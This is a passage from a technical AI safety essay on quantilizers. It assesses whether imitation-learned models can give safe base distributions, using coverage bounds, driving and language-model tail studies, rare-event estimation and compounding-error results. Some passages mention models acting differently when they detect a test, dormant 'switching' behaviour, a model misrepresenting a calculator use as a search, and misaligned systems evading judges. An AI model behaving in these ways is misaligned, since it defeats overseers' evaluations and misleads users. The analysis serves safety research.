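The measure suits best-of-n sampling because an output that the model makes a thousand times too rare will probably be missing from a hundred draws. The paper proves that a low coverage profile is necessary and sufficient for best-of-n to work. If the data source answers a question correctly 10% of the time and Cov_N/10 is 0.001, then the best of about N draws is wrong about 1% of the time.

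Their main theorem shows that next-word prediction achieves good coverage even when the KL divergence is very large. The bound on Cov_N has one term that shrinks as N grows and another that reflects outputs about which the data contain no information. Neither depends explicitly on the length of the text. In an experiment on a graph reasoning task, the KL divergence fell throughout training while coverage sometimes got worse. Selecting a saved version of the model by tournament gave better best-of-n results than selecting the one with the lowest divergence. So even for the kind of error that training controls better, a lower loss doesn't always mean that the model represents uncommon outputs more accurately.

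The theorem gives a quantilizer's designer some confidence that the base distribution still includes the good things people do, but it doesn't limit what else the distribution includes. The paper describes its proof as one-sided. The proof relies only on the fact that a model that gives too little probability to many of the training examples fits the data too poorly to be the best-fitting model.

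The measure has the same limitation. An imitation that drew 80% of its outputs from a foreign source would still give every human output at least a fifth of its proper probability, so its coverage failure would be zero at N = 8, the smallest N in the theorem. Training would rule out this imitation because its loss would be 1.6 nats too high. But an imitation with an error mass of 0.0001 also has perfect coverage, and its loss is not noticeably higher.

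A quantilizer needs the reverse quantity. Let r be the probability that the model takes a costly action that is at least N times as probable under m as under h. The other costly actions add at most N times people's expected cost, so

Σ m(a)·c(a) ≤ N · Σ h(a)·c(a) + C·r.

In the running example r is one in a million, so with N = 2 the right side of the bound is 0.002 + 1, which is close to the true figure. The bound combines the density ratio and total variation inequalities from the critics' case but avoids the main weakness of each, because a few infinite ratios don't make it infinite and harmless errors don't increase it. But none of the guarantees for standard training limits r.

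### Where language models put the missing probability

LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell measured both kinds of error in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022). Nobody knows the true probabilities of real text, so they built artificial languages in which the probability of every sequence is known. They trained LSTMs (an older network design) and Transformers (the design behind current language models) on samples from these languages, then compared the networks' probabilities with the true ones.

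Both kinds of network underestimated the probability of sequences from the language, especially rarer ones. Some of the missing probability went to ill-formed sequences, which the researchers made by altering well-formed ones.

This resembles the pattern critics expect, but it only partly supports them. The underestimated sequences correspond to rare human behaviour, good and bad, so a quantilizer built on such a model would find fewer of the brilliant and disastrous actions that humans occasionally take. The overestimated sequences are foreign, but they are also malformed, and a reasonable proxy would rank most of them near the bottom. The experiment did not measure harm, so it can't show how much of the misplaced probability would fall on sequences that are both harmful and high-scoring. It also used networks from 2022. Larger models trained on more data may misplace less probability, although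 removing the last few millionths would barely reduce the loss.

### Driving, where the human accident rate is known

Traffic is a better test of the tail, because police and government records show how often human drivers crash. In *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*, Cheng, Murray and Burdick estimate the effective failure rate of human drivers at below one in ten million per ten-second stretch. The planning methods they reviewed relied on models of other drivers, and none guaranteed a failure rate below one in a thousand. At that rate, a car would have a safety violation about every three hours.

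The models were tested on highD, a set of drone recordings of German highways, under conditions deliberately chosen to favour them. For each held-out stretch of driving, a model was fitted to the training examples that began in nearly the same way, then checked to see whether the driver stayed within its predicted limits. The model was also given the lane the driver was aiming for. A Gaussian model (the bell curve) was adequate for events with a probability above about 1%. Below that it was highly inaccurate, and combining as many as four bell curves didn't help. A method that estimates the limits directly, without assuming any curve, did better for common events but also deteriorated quickly for rarer ones.

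More data would help only slowly. The amount of data that the second method needed to predict an event accurately grew roughly in proportion to the event's rarity. If that trend continued, predicting one-in-a-hundred-million events would take trillions of kilometres of recorded driving. For comparison, all the cars and trucks in the United States covered about 5 trillion kilometres in 2018. This figure assumes a model that estimates each limit from similar cases. A model that generalizes well might need less data, but its accuracy would then depend on whether it generalizes correctly in the tail.

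Tee, De Candido and colleagues (2023), in *On Learning the Tail Quantiles of Driving Behavior Distributions*, tried to learn the extremes directly. Using the same German recordings, they trained networks, as in behaviour cloning, to predict how hard the following driver accelerates or brakes. The table shows the error of four models at three points of the distribution, in units of 0.0001. Lower is better, and errors are comparable only within a column.

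| Model | Lowest 0.1% | Median | Highest 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 3.13 | 148.53 | 1.78 |
| Separate network for each quantile | 2.18 | 145.71 | 1.53 |
| Flexible generative model | 5.03 | 145.24 | 6.12 |
| Simpler generative model | 16.79 | 145.98 | 12.59 |

At the median, the four models are within about 2% of each other. At the extremes, the worst has about eight times the error of the best, and at the top end, the model that is best at the median has four times the error of the best model there. A designer who chose by accuracy on typical driving would have picked the wrong model for rare driving. Tee and colleagues say they focused on levels such as 99% because data were sparse. Even the most extreme level here, one in a thousand, represents driving far less extreme than a crash.

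### Simulated drivers that crash too often, or never

In *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023) trained a Transformer to imitate the traffic at a busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan. The model reproduced normal driving well, including speeds, distances and how drivers give way, but on its own it produced unrealistically high crash rates. The researchers attributed this to how rarely dangerous situations appeared in the training data. They report the same fault in an earlier simulator that relied on imitation.

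Their complete system crashed 1.25 times per 10,000 kilometres, against a true rate of 1.21. This close match isn't evidence that imitation reproduces rare events at the right rate, because a second component usually corrects the vehicles' behaviour when the network is about to cause a collision, and lets the collision go ahead with a probability that the researchers tuned to real crash statistics. The agreement on near misses is somewhat more informative, since the description of the tuning mentions crash rates and crash types as targets, not near misses. A quantilizer's designer could use the same correction only for harms that a program can recognize in advance and that humans cause at a known rate, whereas the theorem is meant for costs that the agent can't see.

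Wang Chen, Heye Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, criticize this kind of after-the-fact correction and report an error in the opposite direction. They trained a network to predict the average and spread of a vehicle's next acceleration, then simulated highway traffic by using a bell curve to sample deviations from the predicted average. The simulation produced no crashes in 35.3 million miles, when the human rate of about two per million miles would have produced about 70.

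The cause was the bell curve's thin tail. Deviations of more than five predicted standard deviations were, on average, about 70,000 times as common in the recordings as under the Gaussian model. If that model was the standard bell curve the paper describes, about 4% of real accelerations were that extreme. No distribution can have more than 4% of its probability beyond five of its own standard deviations, so the network probably underestimated the ordinary spread as well. When the researchers replaced the bell curve with a shifted power law, whose tail falls off much more slowly, the simulated rate was 3.1 crashes per million miles, which they couldn't distinguish from the real rate in their test. The remaining difference between the two rates would still change the bound by a factor of about 1.5.

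The roundabout network also predicted Gaussian actions, so the Gaussian shape alone doesn't determine the direction of the error. On a highway, vehicles that never brake or swerve sharply mostly stay apart. At a roundabout, however, a car can crash just by entering at an ordinary speed when another car is in the way, and an imitation can make this mistake by misjudging the situation. Small mistakes may also have accumulated over the simulated hours.

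A model that never crashes might be a very good base for a quantilizer, even though it fails as a traffic simulation. But too little extreme behaviour isn't always safe. Suppose that in a certain emergency people brake hard 99.9% of the time and drive on 0.1% of the time, with terrible results. A model that has seen few emergencies might underestimate hard braking, because it is rare on the road as a whole. If the model brakes hard only 90% of the time and drives on the other 10%, it drives on a hundred times as often as people do. A pessimistic imitation avoids this by leaving the missing 9.9% unassigned, but an ordinary one has to assign it to some other action.

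### What the training data contain

Even flawless training reproduces only the source of its data, which for a language model is a body of text. Fan Chen and colleagues therefore measure coverage against the distribution of the training data, and assume that this distribution includes good answers to the tasks of interest. A quantilizer's designer must also assume that the distribution is about as harmless as trusted people.

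Novels and news reports describe murders and explosions far more often than people commit or cause them. If a catastrophic plan appeared in one relevant passage in 10,000, while people carried out such a plan once in a billion decisions, a perfect imitation of the text would produce such plans at 100,000 times the human rate. A prompt that sets up an ordinary working situation should reduce this factor, but it is hard to say by how much.

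Some of the text also comes from language models, because web pages now include their output and developers add synthetic text on purpose. If 1% of the passages that bear on a decision came from earlier models, a perfect imitation of all the text would have an error mass of 0.01 relative to people, a hundred times that of the running example. Text from models need not be more harmful than what people write, and careful filtering could make it less harmful. But people are credible as a base because of their long record, which doesn't cover text written by models.

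Developers also change the proportions of the data. Tee and colleagues duplicated rare examples in their training set so that common ones wouldn't outweigh them. This makes sense for predicting dangerous drivers. But ten copies of every rare example could raise the probability of rare behaviour in a quantilizer's base distribution almost tenfold, and the safety bound would rise with it if the duplicates included the harmful acts.

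Driving data will soon raise the same question as text, because automated cars make up a growing share of recorded traffic. Wang Chen and colleagues measured how heavy-tailed each kind of driver's accelerations are, and got an index of 0.210 for people and 0.209 for automated vehicles. They think the two are probably similar because many automated systems learned from human drivers. Yet the real crash rates they cite are about 2 per million miles for people and between 0.6 and 1.0 for automated vehicles. Two sources can therefore have almost the same tail index and still differ by a factor of two or more in how often harm results.

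### Evidence that would show the direction of the error

The studies of language and driving found errors in both directions, so an imitation may make harmful acts either more or less likely than they are among humans. Each kind of model has to be checked for each kind of harm, and the two errors require different tests.

Checking the probability that the model assigns to recorded human actions can show whether it understates how often people do rare, harmful things. If it consistently does, the error is in the direction the safety bound allows, provided the missing probability went to harmless actions. This test can't detect harmful behaviour that the model has introduced, because that behaviour doesn't appear in the human records. Someone has to sample from the model and recognize the harm.

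A cleaner experiment would train the imitator on a teacher network instead of people, because the teacher's probabilities are available. Fan Chen and colleagues note that the coverage profile can be calculated in this setting. A researcher could train a teacher to take some harmful action once in 1,000 decisions, train a student on the teacher's outputs, and compare the two probabilities, then repeat this at one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. The student should also be tested in situations missing from its training data, and the comparison should include harmful actions that the teacher almost never takes. If the student's probability of harmful action stayed at or below the teacher's as the actions became rarer, that would be evidence in favour of learned bases. If the ratio of the student's probability to the teacher's climbed, its rate of increase could be used to estimate the excess at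 one in a billion, although applying the result to human behaviour would also require assuming that people are as easy to imitate as a network.

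## Whether an imitation's rare costs can be measured before use

The bound depends on the model's own expected cost, and a designer can sample from the model as often as the budget allows. Testing could therefore answer many doubts about a learned base without any knowledge of its training or any argument about how closely it resembles people. But the most important costs are so rare that even a large test will usually include none of them.

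### What a clean test shows

If n independent samples of a model's decisions contain no catastrophe, the model's catastrophe rate per decision is below about 3/n, at 95% confidence. This result is called the rule of three. If the rate is p, the chance that n samples contain no catastrophe is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when np equals ln 20, or about 3, so if the rate were above 3/n, the samples would include at least one catastrophe more than 95% of the time.

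A quantilizer at q = 0.001 can make a catastrophe up to 1,000 times as likely as it is under the base distribution. To keep the chance of catastrophe below one in a million per decision, the designer needs a base rate below one in a billion, and confirming that rate by sampling takes three billion samples without a catastrophe.

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.9% takes only 2.3 times as many samples, while showing that the catastrophe rate is ten times lower takes ten times as many. If one catastrophe turns up in n samples, the 95% upper limit on the rate rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the designer needs about 4.7 billion samples with no second catastrophe to show that the rate is below one in a billion.

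A model must also be much safer than the standard to pass reliably. The people in the running example cause a disaster once in a billion decisions, so a perfect imitation of them would produce three billion samples without a disaster only 5% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, a model would need a disaster rate of about one in 60 billion.

Testing the finished quantilizer requires less judging than testing the base distribution. Three million outputs with no costly ones among them show that the quantilizer's rate of costly outputs is below one in a million. At q = 0.001, each output takes about a thousand draws from the base, so the computer still generates three billion samples, but someone has to judge only three million. The result holds only for the proxy utility and quantile tested, whereas a test of the base that finds no costly samples covers every proxy utility.

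### What the human record offers instead

The same arithmetic applies to people. Showing that their disaster rate is below one in a billion takes three billion recorded decisions without a disaster. A million people who each make ten such decisions a day would produce that many in 300 days, but somebody would have to notice and record every disaster. Counts of this kind exist for road traffic but probably not for most other work.

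Trust in people rests mostly on other evidence. Employers, licensing bodies, courts and insurers watch what people do, and someone who wants to do something drastic usually needs help from others. People have also lived through wars, power cuts and the arrival of new machines, many of which no test designer would have thought to include. Most people don't want to cause a disaster, and others understand their motives well enough to predict roughly how they will act in a new situation.

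Background knowledge about people can replace a lot of data. An evaluator who initially considers every rate of harm between 0 and 1 equally likely needs about a billion harmless samples before putting the chance of harm at one in a billion. An evaluator with good reason to expect a tiny rate can start with a much lower estimate. But using knowledge about people to judge a model assumes that the model acts like them in rare cases, which is the point in dispute. Copies of a model also share the same weaknesses, unlike a group of employees.

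Still, nobody understands human motives well enough to tell a rate of one in a billion from one in a hundred million, and that difference changes the bound by a factor of ten.

### Harms of very different sizes

The theorem concerns expected cost, which is harder to estimate than a rate. The table gives an invented model with four kinds of harm.

| Chance per decision | Cost | Share of expected cost | Average number in a million samples |
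|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 1 in a billion | 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1 in a trillion | 10 billion | 0.01 | 0.000001 |

The true expected cost is 0.013, and the rarest harm contributes more than half of it. In a test of a million samples, the first harm occurs often enough to be measured accurately, the second occurs once or twice or not at all, and the other two almost never occur. The average cost in the sample will therefore usually be between 0.001 and 0.003.

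A test that finds no costly actions limits the imitation's expected cost only if the designer also has an upper bound C on the cost of any single action, which sampling cannot provide. Given C, n samples with no costly actions show that expected cost is below about 3C/n. With three billion samples and C = 1,000,000, this limit is 0.001, which bounds the quantilizer's expected cost at 0.1 when q = 0.01. If C is ten billion, the limit is 10 and the quantilizer's bound is 1,000.

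### Recognizing the harm

Every such count depends on the tester recognizing harmful outputs. Reviewing three billion samples at a minute each would take about 30,000 people a full year, so a program has to classify most of the samples.

If the judge catches only half of all catastrophes, the upper limit on their rate rises from 3/n to 6/n, which is tolerable, but there is no limit for any kind of catastrophe the judge never recognizes. False alarms are also a problem. A judge that wrongly flags one in 100,000 harmless outputs would produce 30,000 alarms in three billion samples, and people would have to check them all to find one real catastrophe.

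Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used language models as judges in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They list the judges' mistakes among their method's limitations, and add that a sufficiently strong misaligned system could do harm that escapes detection. A test therefore covers only harms that the judge can detect, which is the same limit that applies to the betting game over learnable costs.

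### Situations in the test and in use

A test result is an average over the situations in the test. Suppose that one situation in a million is an emergency. Three billion samples then include about 3,000 from emergencies, and if none leads to a catastrophe, the catastrophe rate within emergencies is below about one in 1,000. A quantilizer at q = 0.001 could still cause a catastrophe in every emergency. Its overall rate would be one in a million, as the designer intended. But if emergencies were a hundred times as common in use as in the test, the overall rate would rise to one in 10,000.

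Small differences between situations can also matter. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 harmful questions in 25 ways each, much as different users might. The estimated probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one question and model, it rose from about one in seven million to one in 700 with the worst rewording.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a test designed to resemble real use. The company takes recent conversations with an existing model, removes the last answer and has a new model write a replacement. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report results from about 1.3 million conversations across four releases. For GPT-5.4, they finalised their predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking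 at the real rates.

Across the releases, the median prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents this as a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Simply assuming that each rate would match the previous model's was about as accurate overall, although the simulation was usually more accurate where rates had changed by at least half.

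These results are impressive for fairly common misbehaviour, but a quantilizer's safety bound requires evidence about much rarer events. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. It also warns that a failure occurring once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a million samples.

Models may behave differently when they recognize a test, and replaying real conversations also helps with this problem. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of simulated traffic as a test, compared with almost 100% of traditional tests. An imitation of people could have the same problem, because people often behave better under inspection and a good imitation would reproduce that. Replays can't expose the switching programs described by Cohen and colleagues, which act like people until something unprecedented happens.

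### Estimating events too rare to sample

Importance sampling can estimate a small probability with far fewer samples than plain sampling. For example, to estimate how often a fair coin gives twenty heads in a row, a tester could toss a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. The biased coin succeeds in about 12% of attempts. Twenty heads in a row is (0.5/0.9)^20, or about 0.0000078, times as likely with a fair coin, so the tester counts each success as only that fraction of a success. Multiplying the two figures gives the correct probability, about one in a million, and a few hundred attempts are enough for a good estimate.

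Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested such methods on three tiny language models with one, two and four layers. They asked how often a random input makes a particular token (a word or piece of a word) the model's top prediction. They chose tokens for which this happens between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs, and measured the true rates with about 4.3 billion runs. Each method was allowed only 65,536 runs, too few for plain sampling to reliably find such inputs.

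Importance sampling did best. A second approach, which fits a distribution to the model's internal activity and extrapolates into its tail, also beat plain sampling. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because importance sampling has to find inputs that trigger the event, which may be impossible. For example, nobody can feasibly find an input that makes a cryptographic hash function produce a chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the function's outputs as random.

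Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, showed on the same benchmark that importance sampling often found no triggering input for the rarest events and so estimated their probability as exactly zero. A designer who believed this estimate could choose any q. Wu and Hilton had adjusted for zeros using the true probabilities, which a designer wouldn't have.

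The best extrapolation method instead overestimated the probabilities of the rarest events. Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones, as when a one-in-a-billion event is treated as nine successive one-in-ten steps. Its estimates were less biased but more scattered. The extrapolation method scored better when the scoring penalized underestimates heavily. A cautious quantilizer designer should probably prefer it too, because overestimating the base's cost leads only to a larger q and a less capable agent.

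The work above concerns single tokens from very small models. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, applied the step-by-step idea to 12 larger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using as few as 200 evaluations. They estimated how often the models produce extremely long answers and, for ten of them, extremely repetitive ones. Both behaviours come in degrees, so a program can tell when one answer is closer to the extreme than another. A fatal flaw in a bridge design may have no intermediate stages. The estimates also varied substantially with the artificial distribution of prompts, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as rates in actual use.

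Angell and colleagues come closest to what a quantilizer's designer needs, because they estimate the probability of a harmful answer, however it is worded. They first showed that sampling one answer per question can be misleading. With one sample for each of 313 harmful questions, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully. With 10,000 samples per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. They then used importance sampling, drawing answers from a related model that gives harmful answers more often. This matched the estimates from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

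The researchers checked these estimates against 10,000 plain samples per question, which is too few to reliably check probabilities far below one in 10,000. Some of their estimates are below one in a billion, and the experiment does not confirm them. The method can also miss a kind of harm that the related model seldom produces.

### Forecasting from the worst cases seen

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a query can carry some risk even if the model has never answered it harmfully. They measure the probability p that each test query produces a given behaviour, and convert it to a score ψ = −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for high scores

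ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) ≈ a·ψ + b,

where a and b are constants. The researchers fit this line to the ten riskiest queries and extend it. A test of 1,000 queries can then provide a forecast of the riskiest query in 100,000.

Of the misuse forecasts that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the truth. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% of forecasts of the riskiest query were that close, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time.

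A quantilizer's designer would care more about the chance that at least one of many queries leads to harm. Forecasts of this chance based on 1,000 queries were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 20. An underestimate of that size would make the safety bound about 20 times too low.

Jones and colleagues forecast at most three orders of magnitude beyond their test sets so they could check the results. They also assume that queries in testing and in use come from the same distribution. For a learned imitation, the assumption that the fitted trend continues beyond the tested range may be more doubtful. If the ten riskiest queries reflect ordinary carelessness and a catastrophe would come from an unrelated fault in the model, those queries provide no information about it. The driver models that fitted ordinary traffic but failed below 1% illustrate the risk of this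 kind of extrapolation.

### Which quantiles a test could certify

To keep the quantilizer's chance of catastrophe below t, a designer needs a base rate of catastrophe below q·t. By the rule of three, if n samples contain no catastrophes, the base rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence, so any q of at least 3/(n·t) meets the target at that confidence level. The table gives the smallest such q for two values of t. These values depend on the judge recognizing every catastrophe and on the test situations matching those in which the quantilizer is used.

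| Clean samples from the base | Limit on the base rate | Smallest q for a chance below 1 in 10,000 | Smallest q for a chance below 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | None | None |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 0.03 | None |
| 100 million | 3 in 100 million | 0.0003 | 0.03 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 0.00001 | 0.001 |

"None" means that the test can't certify even plain imitation, with q = 1. A million samples, roughly the scale of OpenAI's study, would let a designer select from the top 3% of actions if one catastrophe in 10,000 decisions were acceptable. That rate would be too high for a real catastrophe. Even at the stricter limit of one in a million, an agent that made a million decisions could have a 63% chance of causing at least one.

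A large developer could probably sample three billion short decisions and have another model judge them, since people already send language models billions of queries a day. Importance sampling would reduce the number to 150 to 300 million if it saved as much effort at these probabilities as it did at one in 10,000, but nobody has shown that it does.

If catastrophes are more common in use than in testing, these quantiles rise in proportion. If they were 21 times as common, as calculator hacking was in GPT-5.4, the smallest q in the bottom right corner would rise from 0.001 to 0.021. Tasks that need very strong selection would require far more samples than these tests provide. Taylor's Sudoku solver needs a q of about one in a million, so meeting the stricter limit would take three trillion clean samples.

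## Errors and selection over long outputs

The quantilizer theorem holds for any choice of what counts as one action. For a system that writes text, an action could be a single word, a message or a complete plan of 10,000 words. Longer actions contain more imitation errors, while shorter ones require the agent to select more often.

### How errors add up

Suppose an imitation departs from human behaviour with probability one in 10,000 at each word, and 1% of these errors are catastrophic. If errors are independent, a text of T words contains no errors with probability 0.9999^T. The last column of the table gives the worst case for a quantilizer that selects whole texts at q = 0.01, where every catastrophic text scores in the top 1%.

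| Length in words | Texts with any error | Texts with a catastrophic error | Worst case after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100 | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 1 in 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1% | Nearly certain |

At a per-word error rate of one in a million, a 100-word text has about a 0.0001 chance of containing an error. If q is also 0.0001, texts with errors could fill the entire top slice from which the quantilizer samples. At 10,000 words, the chance of an error exceeds any q a designer would want to use, and reducing it to 0.0001 would require a per-word error rate of one in 100 million.

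Most of these errors would be odd but harmless words. The harm people cause also adds up over a long text. If people cause one disaster per billion words, they cause one per 100,000 texts of 10,000 words each. The model's rate per text is about a thousand times as high, the same ratio as for a single word. If errors are independent, longer texts therefore raise the absolute risk but don't make the model worse relative to people. The ratio gets worse if one error makes the next more likely.

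### One mistake leading to another

A model that makes a mistake may end up in a situation that people never got into, so its training data don't show what to do next. *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning* (Brantley, Sun and Henaff, 2020) restates Ross and Bagnell's 2010 bound on the effect of such mistakes. Let ε be the average probability that the model departs from the expert in situations the expert visits, and let each of T steps have a cost between 0 and 1. The model's total cost then exceeds the expert's by at most T²·ε. Roughly, this is because the model departs at some point with probability at most T·ε, and it may then incur the maximum cost on up to T steps.

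A world with three states comes close to this worst case. The expert spends the first of its T steps in the first state, stays in the second for the rest and never enters the third. A model that errs in the first state with probability T·ε, and nowhere else the expert goes, has an average error of ε over the expert's steps. But the error can take it to the third state, where it may keep acting wrongly until the end. With ε = 0.0001, the limit on the extra cost is 1 for 100 steps and 100 for 1,000 steps. For 10,000 steps it is 10,000, the highest cost possible, so the bound is useless.

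A 2011 result replaces T² with T if the learner can ask the expert what to do in situations the learner itself reaches. The result also requires a limit on how much harm a single wrong action can do when the expert takes over afterwards. That limit is small for a car that drifts slightly out of its lane, but for an irreversible disaster it is the full harm of the disaster.

Brantley and colleagues train an ensemble and penalize the learner where the ensemble's members disagree, which pushes the learner back towards familiar situations without asking the expert. They tested this in the three-state world over 500 trials of up to 500 steps each. Plain imitation did well on average but very badly in some trials, while their method did well in all 500. Occasional bad runs matter for a quantilizer because selection can make them more common.

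### Guarantees that don't depend on length

The quadratic bound is no longer the best available. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that ordinary imitation training can have a guarantee in which length doesn't appear. The log losses of all the steps add up to the log loss of the whole sequence, so training on single steps also fits a distribution over whole sequences. With n recorded sequences and N candidate models, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

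D² ≤ 2·ln(N/δ)/n.

Here D² is the squared Hellinger distance between the model's sequences and the expert's. It is related to total variation distance but compares the square roots of probabilities. The proof also uses an inequality that suits a quantilizer. If a whole sequence costs between 0 and C, then

model's expected cost ≤ 2 · people's expected cost + C·D².

A quantilizer that selects whole sequences has an expected cost of at most the right side divided by q. In the running example, C is 1,000,000, so keeping the second term to 0.001 requires a D² of one in a billion. By the formula, reaching that D² with 24 million candidate models and 95% confidence takes 40 billion recorded plans, and a plan of 10,000 words counts as only one. The bound no longer depends on length, but it still depends on the largest possible cost.

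This is consistent with the table, which held the error per word fixed. Longer recordings contain more examples, and a network that uses the same parameters at every step can learn from all of them, so its error per word can fall as texts get longer. If each step has its own parameters, the dependence on length returns.

The guarantee also assumes that the expert is among the candidate models. Foster and colleagues ensured this in their experiments by using networks as experts and giving the imitators the same architecture. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, longer episodes didn't make the imitator noticeably worse relative to the expert. In a task where the network had to close a series of brackets in the right order, the imitator got worse as the sequences got longer. The researchers say this is because longer sequences need a more complex network.

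No candidate network imitates people perfectly, and training can select one whose error grows with the length of the text. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) study this problem in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. Even if the best candidate's squared Hellinger distance from the target is ε² over whole texts of T words, next-word training can pick a candidate whose squared distance is of order ε²·T, up to the maximum. With ε² = 0.0001 and T = 10,000, that is of order 1, so the existence of a good candidate does not ensure that training picks a good one. Any training objective that adds up losses word by word has this weakness. A method that compares whole distributions avoids it in principle but takes too much computation to be practical.

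Errors in the recordings also make long outputs harder to imitate. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers an expert whose action is replaced by noise with probability η at each of T steps, and a learner that tries to match the expert without the noise. Once η exceeds roughly 1/T, the number of recordings the learner needs grows exponentially with T. For example, if one word in 100 is noise, only about one in 23,000 texts of 1,000 words is free of noise. The growth is polynomial again if the learner can ask the noisy expert what to do in the situations the learner reaches.

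A quantilizer's designer may not need to remove human mistakes, because the human safety record already includes them. The result matters more when the noise comes from other sources, such as faulty transcription or text written by other models.

### Assumptions that leave out disasters

Research on robot control uses different assumptions to limit how errors grow. In *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, Cao and Xie (2026) study imitators that round continuous actions to a fixed set of values. (This quantization is unrelated to quantilizers.) They show that the rounding errors grow only polynomially with length if the system is stable, meaning that small differences in action don't push it far off course, and if similar situations produce similar action probabilities. Without such conditions, errors can grow exponentially.

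Seo (2026), in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, derives limits on a robot's chance of failure over a fixed period by assuming that its action errors are independent and sub-Gaussian, meaning that large errors are at least as rare as under some bell curve. These assumptions may describe a robot arm in normal use, but stability fails near a cliff edge. The sub-Gaussian assumption also rules out the rare, very large errors that a quantilizer might select, and the highway recordings didn't have the thin tail it requires.

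Some of these results include a maximum cost in the formula, and others assume that extreme errors almost never happen, so none of them covers rare costs that have no upper limit.

### Selecting again and again

Even with a perfect imitation, repeated selection can undo the guarantee. A quantilizer that selects at every step can make each step up to 1/q times as probable. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of its steps' probabilities, so over T steps the density ratio can reach

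(1/q)^T.

Suppose a person on a clifftop steps left with probability 10% at each of ten steps, and falls only if all ten steps are to the left. The chance of a fall is one in ten billion. If the proxy scores left steps higher, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 at each step always goes left and certainly falls. A quantilizer that selects once among whole ten-step paths, also at q = 0.1, falls with probability at most one in a billion.

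To keep the total factor at 100 over 10,000 words, a designer would have to set q to about 0.9995 for each word. The agent would then discard only the worst 0.05% of the next-word probability, so word-by-word selection would achieve very little. (The difference between a limit per word and a limit for the whole text also matters for KL budgets, as in Cohen and colleagues' experiment.)

Taylor illustrates the problem with two games. In each, the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and earns that amount, and the base distribution picks numbers uniformly. An agent that quantilizes each game separately at q = 1/8 always picks two numbers between 0.875 and 1. The base distribution does so with probability 1/64. If only those pairs carry hidden cost, the agent's expected cost is 64 times that of the base distribution.

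An agent that instead quantilizes the pair of games at q = 1/8 picks uniformly among pairs that add up to at least 1.5. One in eight of these pairs lies in the costly corner, so the agent's expected cost is only 8 times the base's. Its average reward is also lower, at 1.67 compared with 1.875 for separate selection. At q = 1/64, which allows the same factor of 64 as separate selection, its average reward would be about 1.88. Separate selection therefore gives up very little reward here compared with the best possible rule for the same guarantee, but that guarantee is much weaker than q = 1/8 suggests.

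Separate selection is fine if the games don't affect each other and the total cost is the sum of the games' costs. Each game's cost is then at most 1/q times its cost under the base, so the same bound holds for the total. The clifftop example fails the first condition because each step changes where the next one starts.

Taylor also gives a case in which the harm depends entirely on the sequence of actions. An AI buys or sells one share every minute, and the base distribution does each half the time. Another computer records every sale as a 1 and every purchase as a 0, and after a million minutes runs the result as a program. One particular sequence of trades would launch a hostile AI. No single trade is more than twice as probable as under the base distribution, so a designer who added up the harm from individual trades would expect at most twice the base's harm. But an agent that always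 produced the harmful sequence would make it up to 2^1,000,000 times as probable.

Taylor notes that quantilizing each trade independently would not lead to this outcome, and she suspects that independent quantilization is usually not dangerous. She asks whether some condition on costs could permit independent quantilization while ruling out the hidden program. Her intuition seems most convincing when each score depends only on that minute's trade. It is less convincing for a language model whose score for each word predicts how good the finished text will be, because thousands of word choices then contribute to the same plan.

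### Whole plans or single steps

Selecting whole plans keeps the factor at 1/q, but it requires an imitation that assigns accurate probabilities to whole plans, and errors accumulate in those probabilities. The agent must also generate many plans for each decision, which is practical for text. For plans that depend on how the world responds, the agent needs a simulator, which has its own errors.

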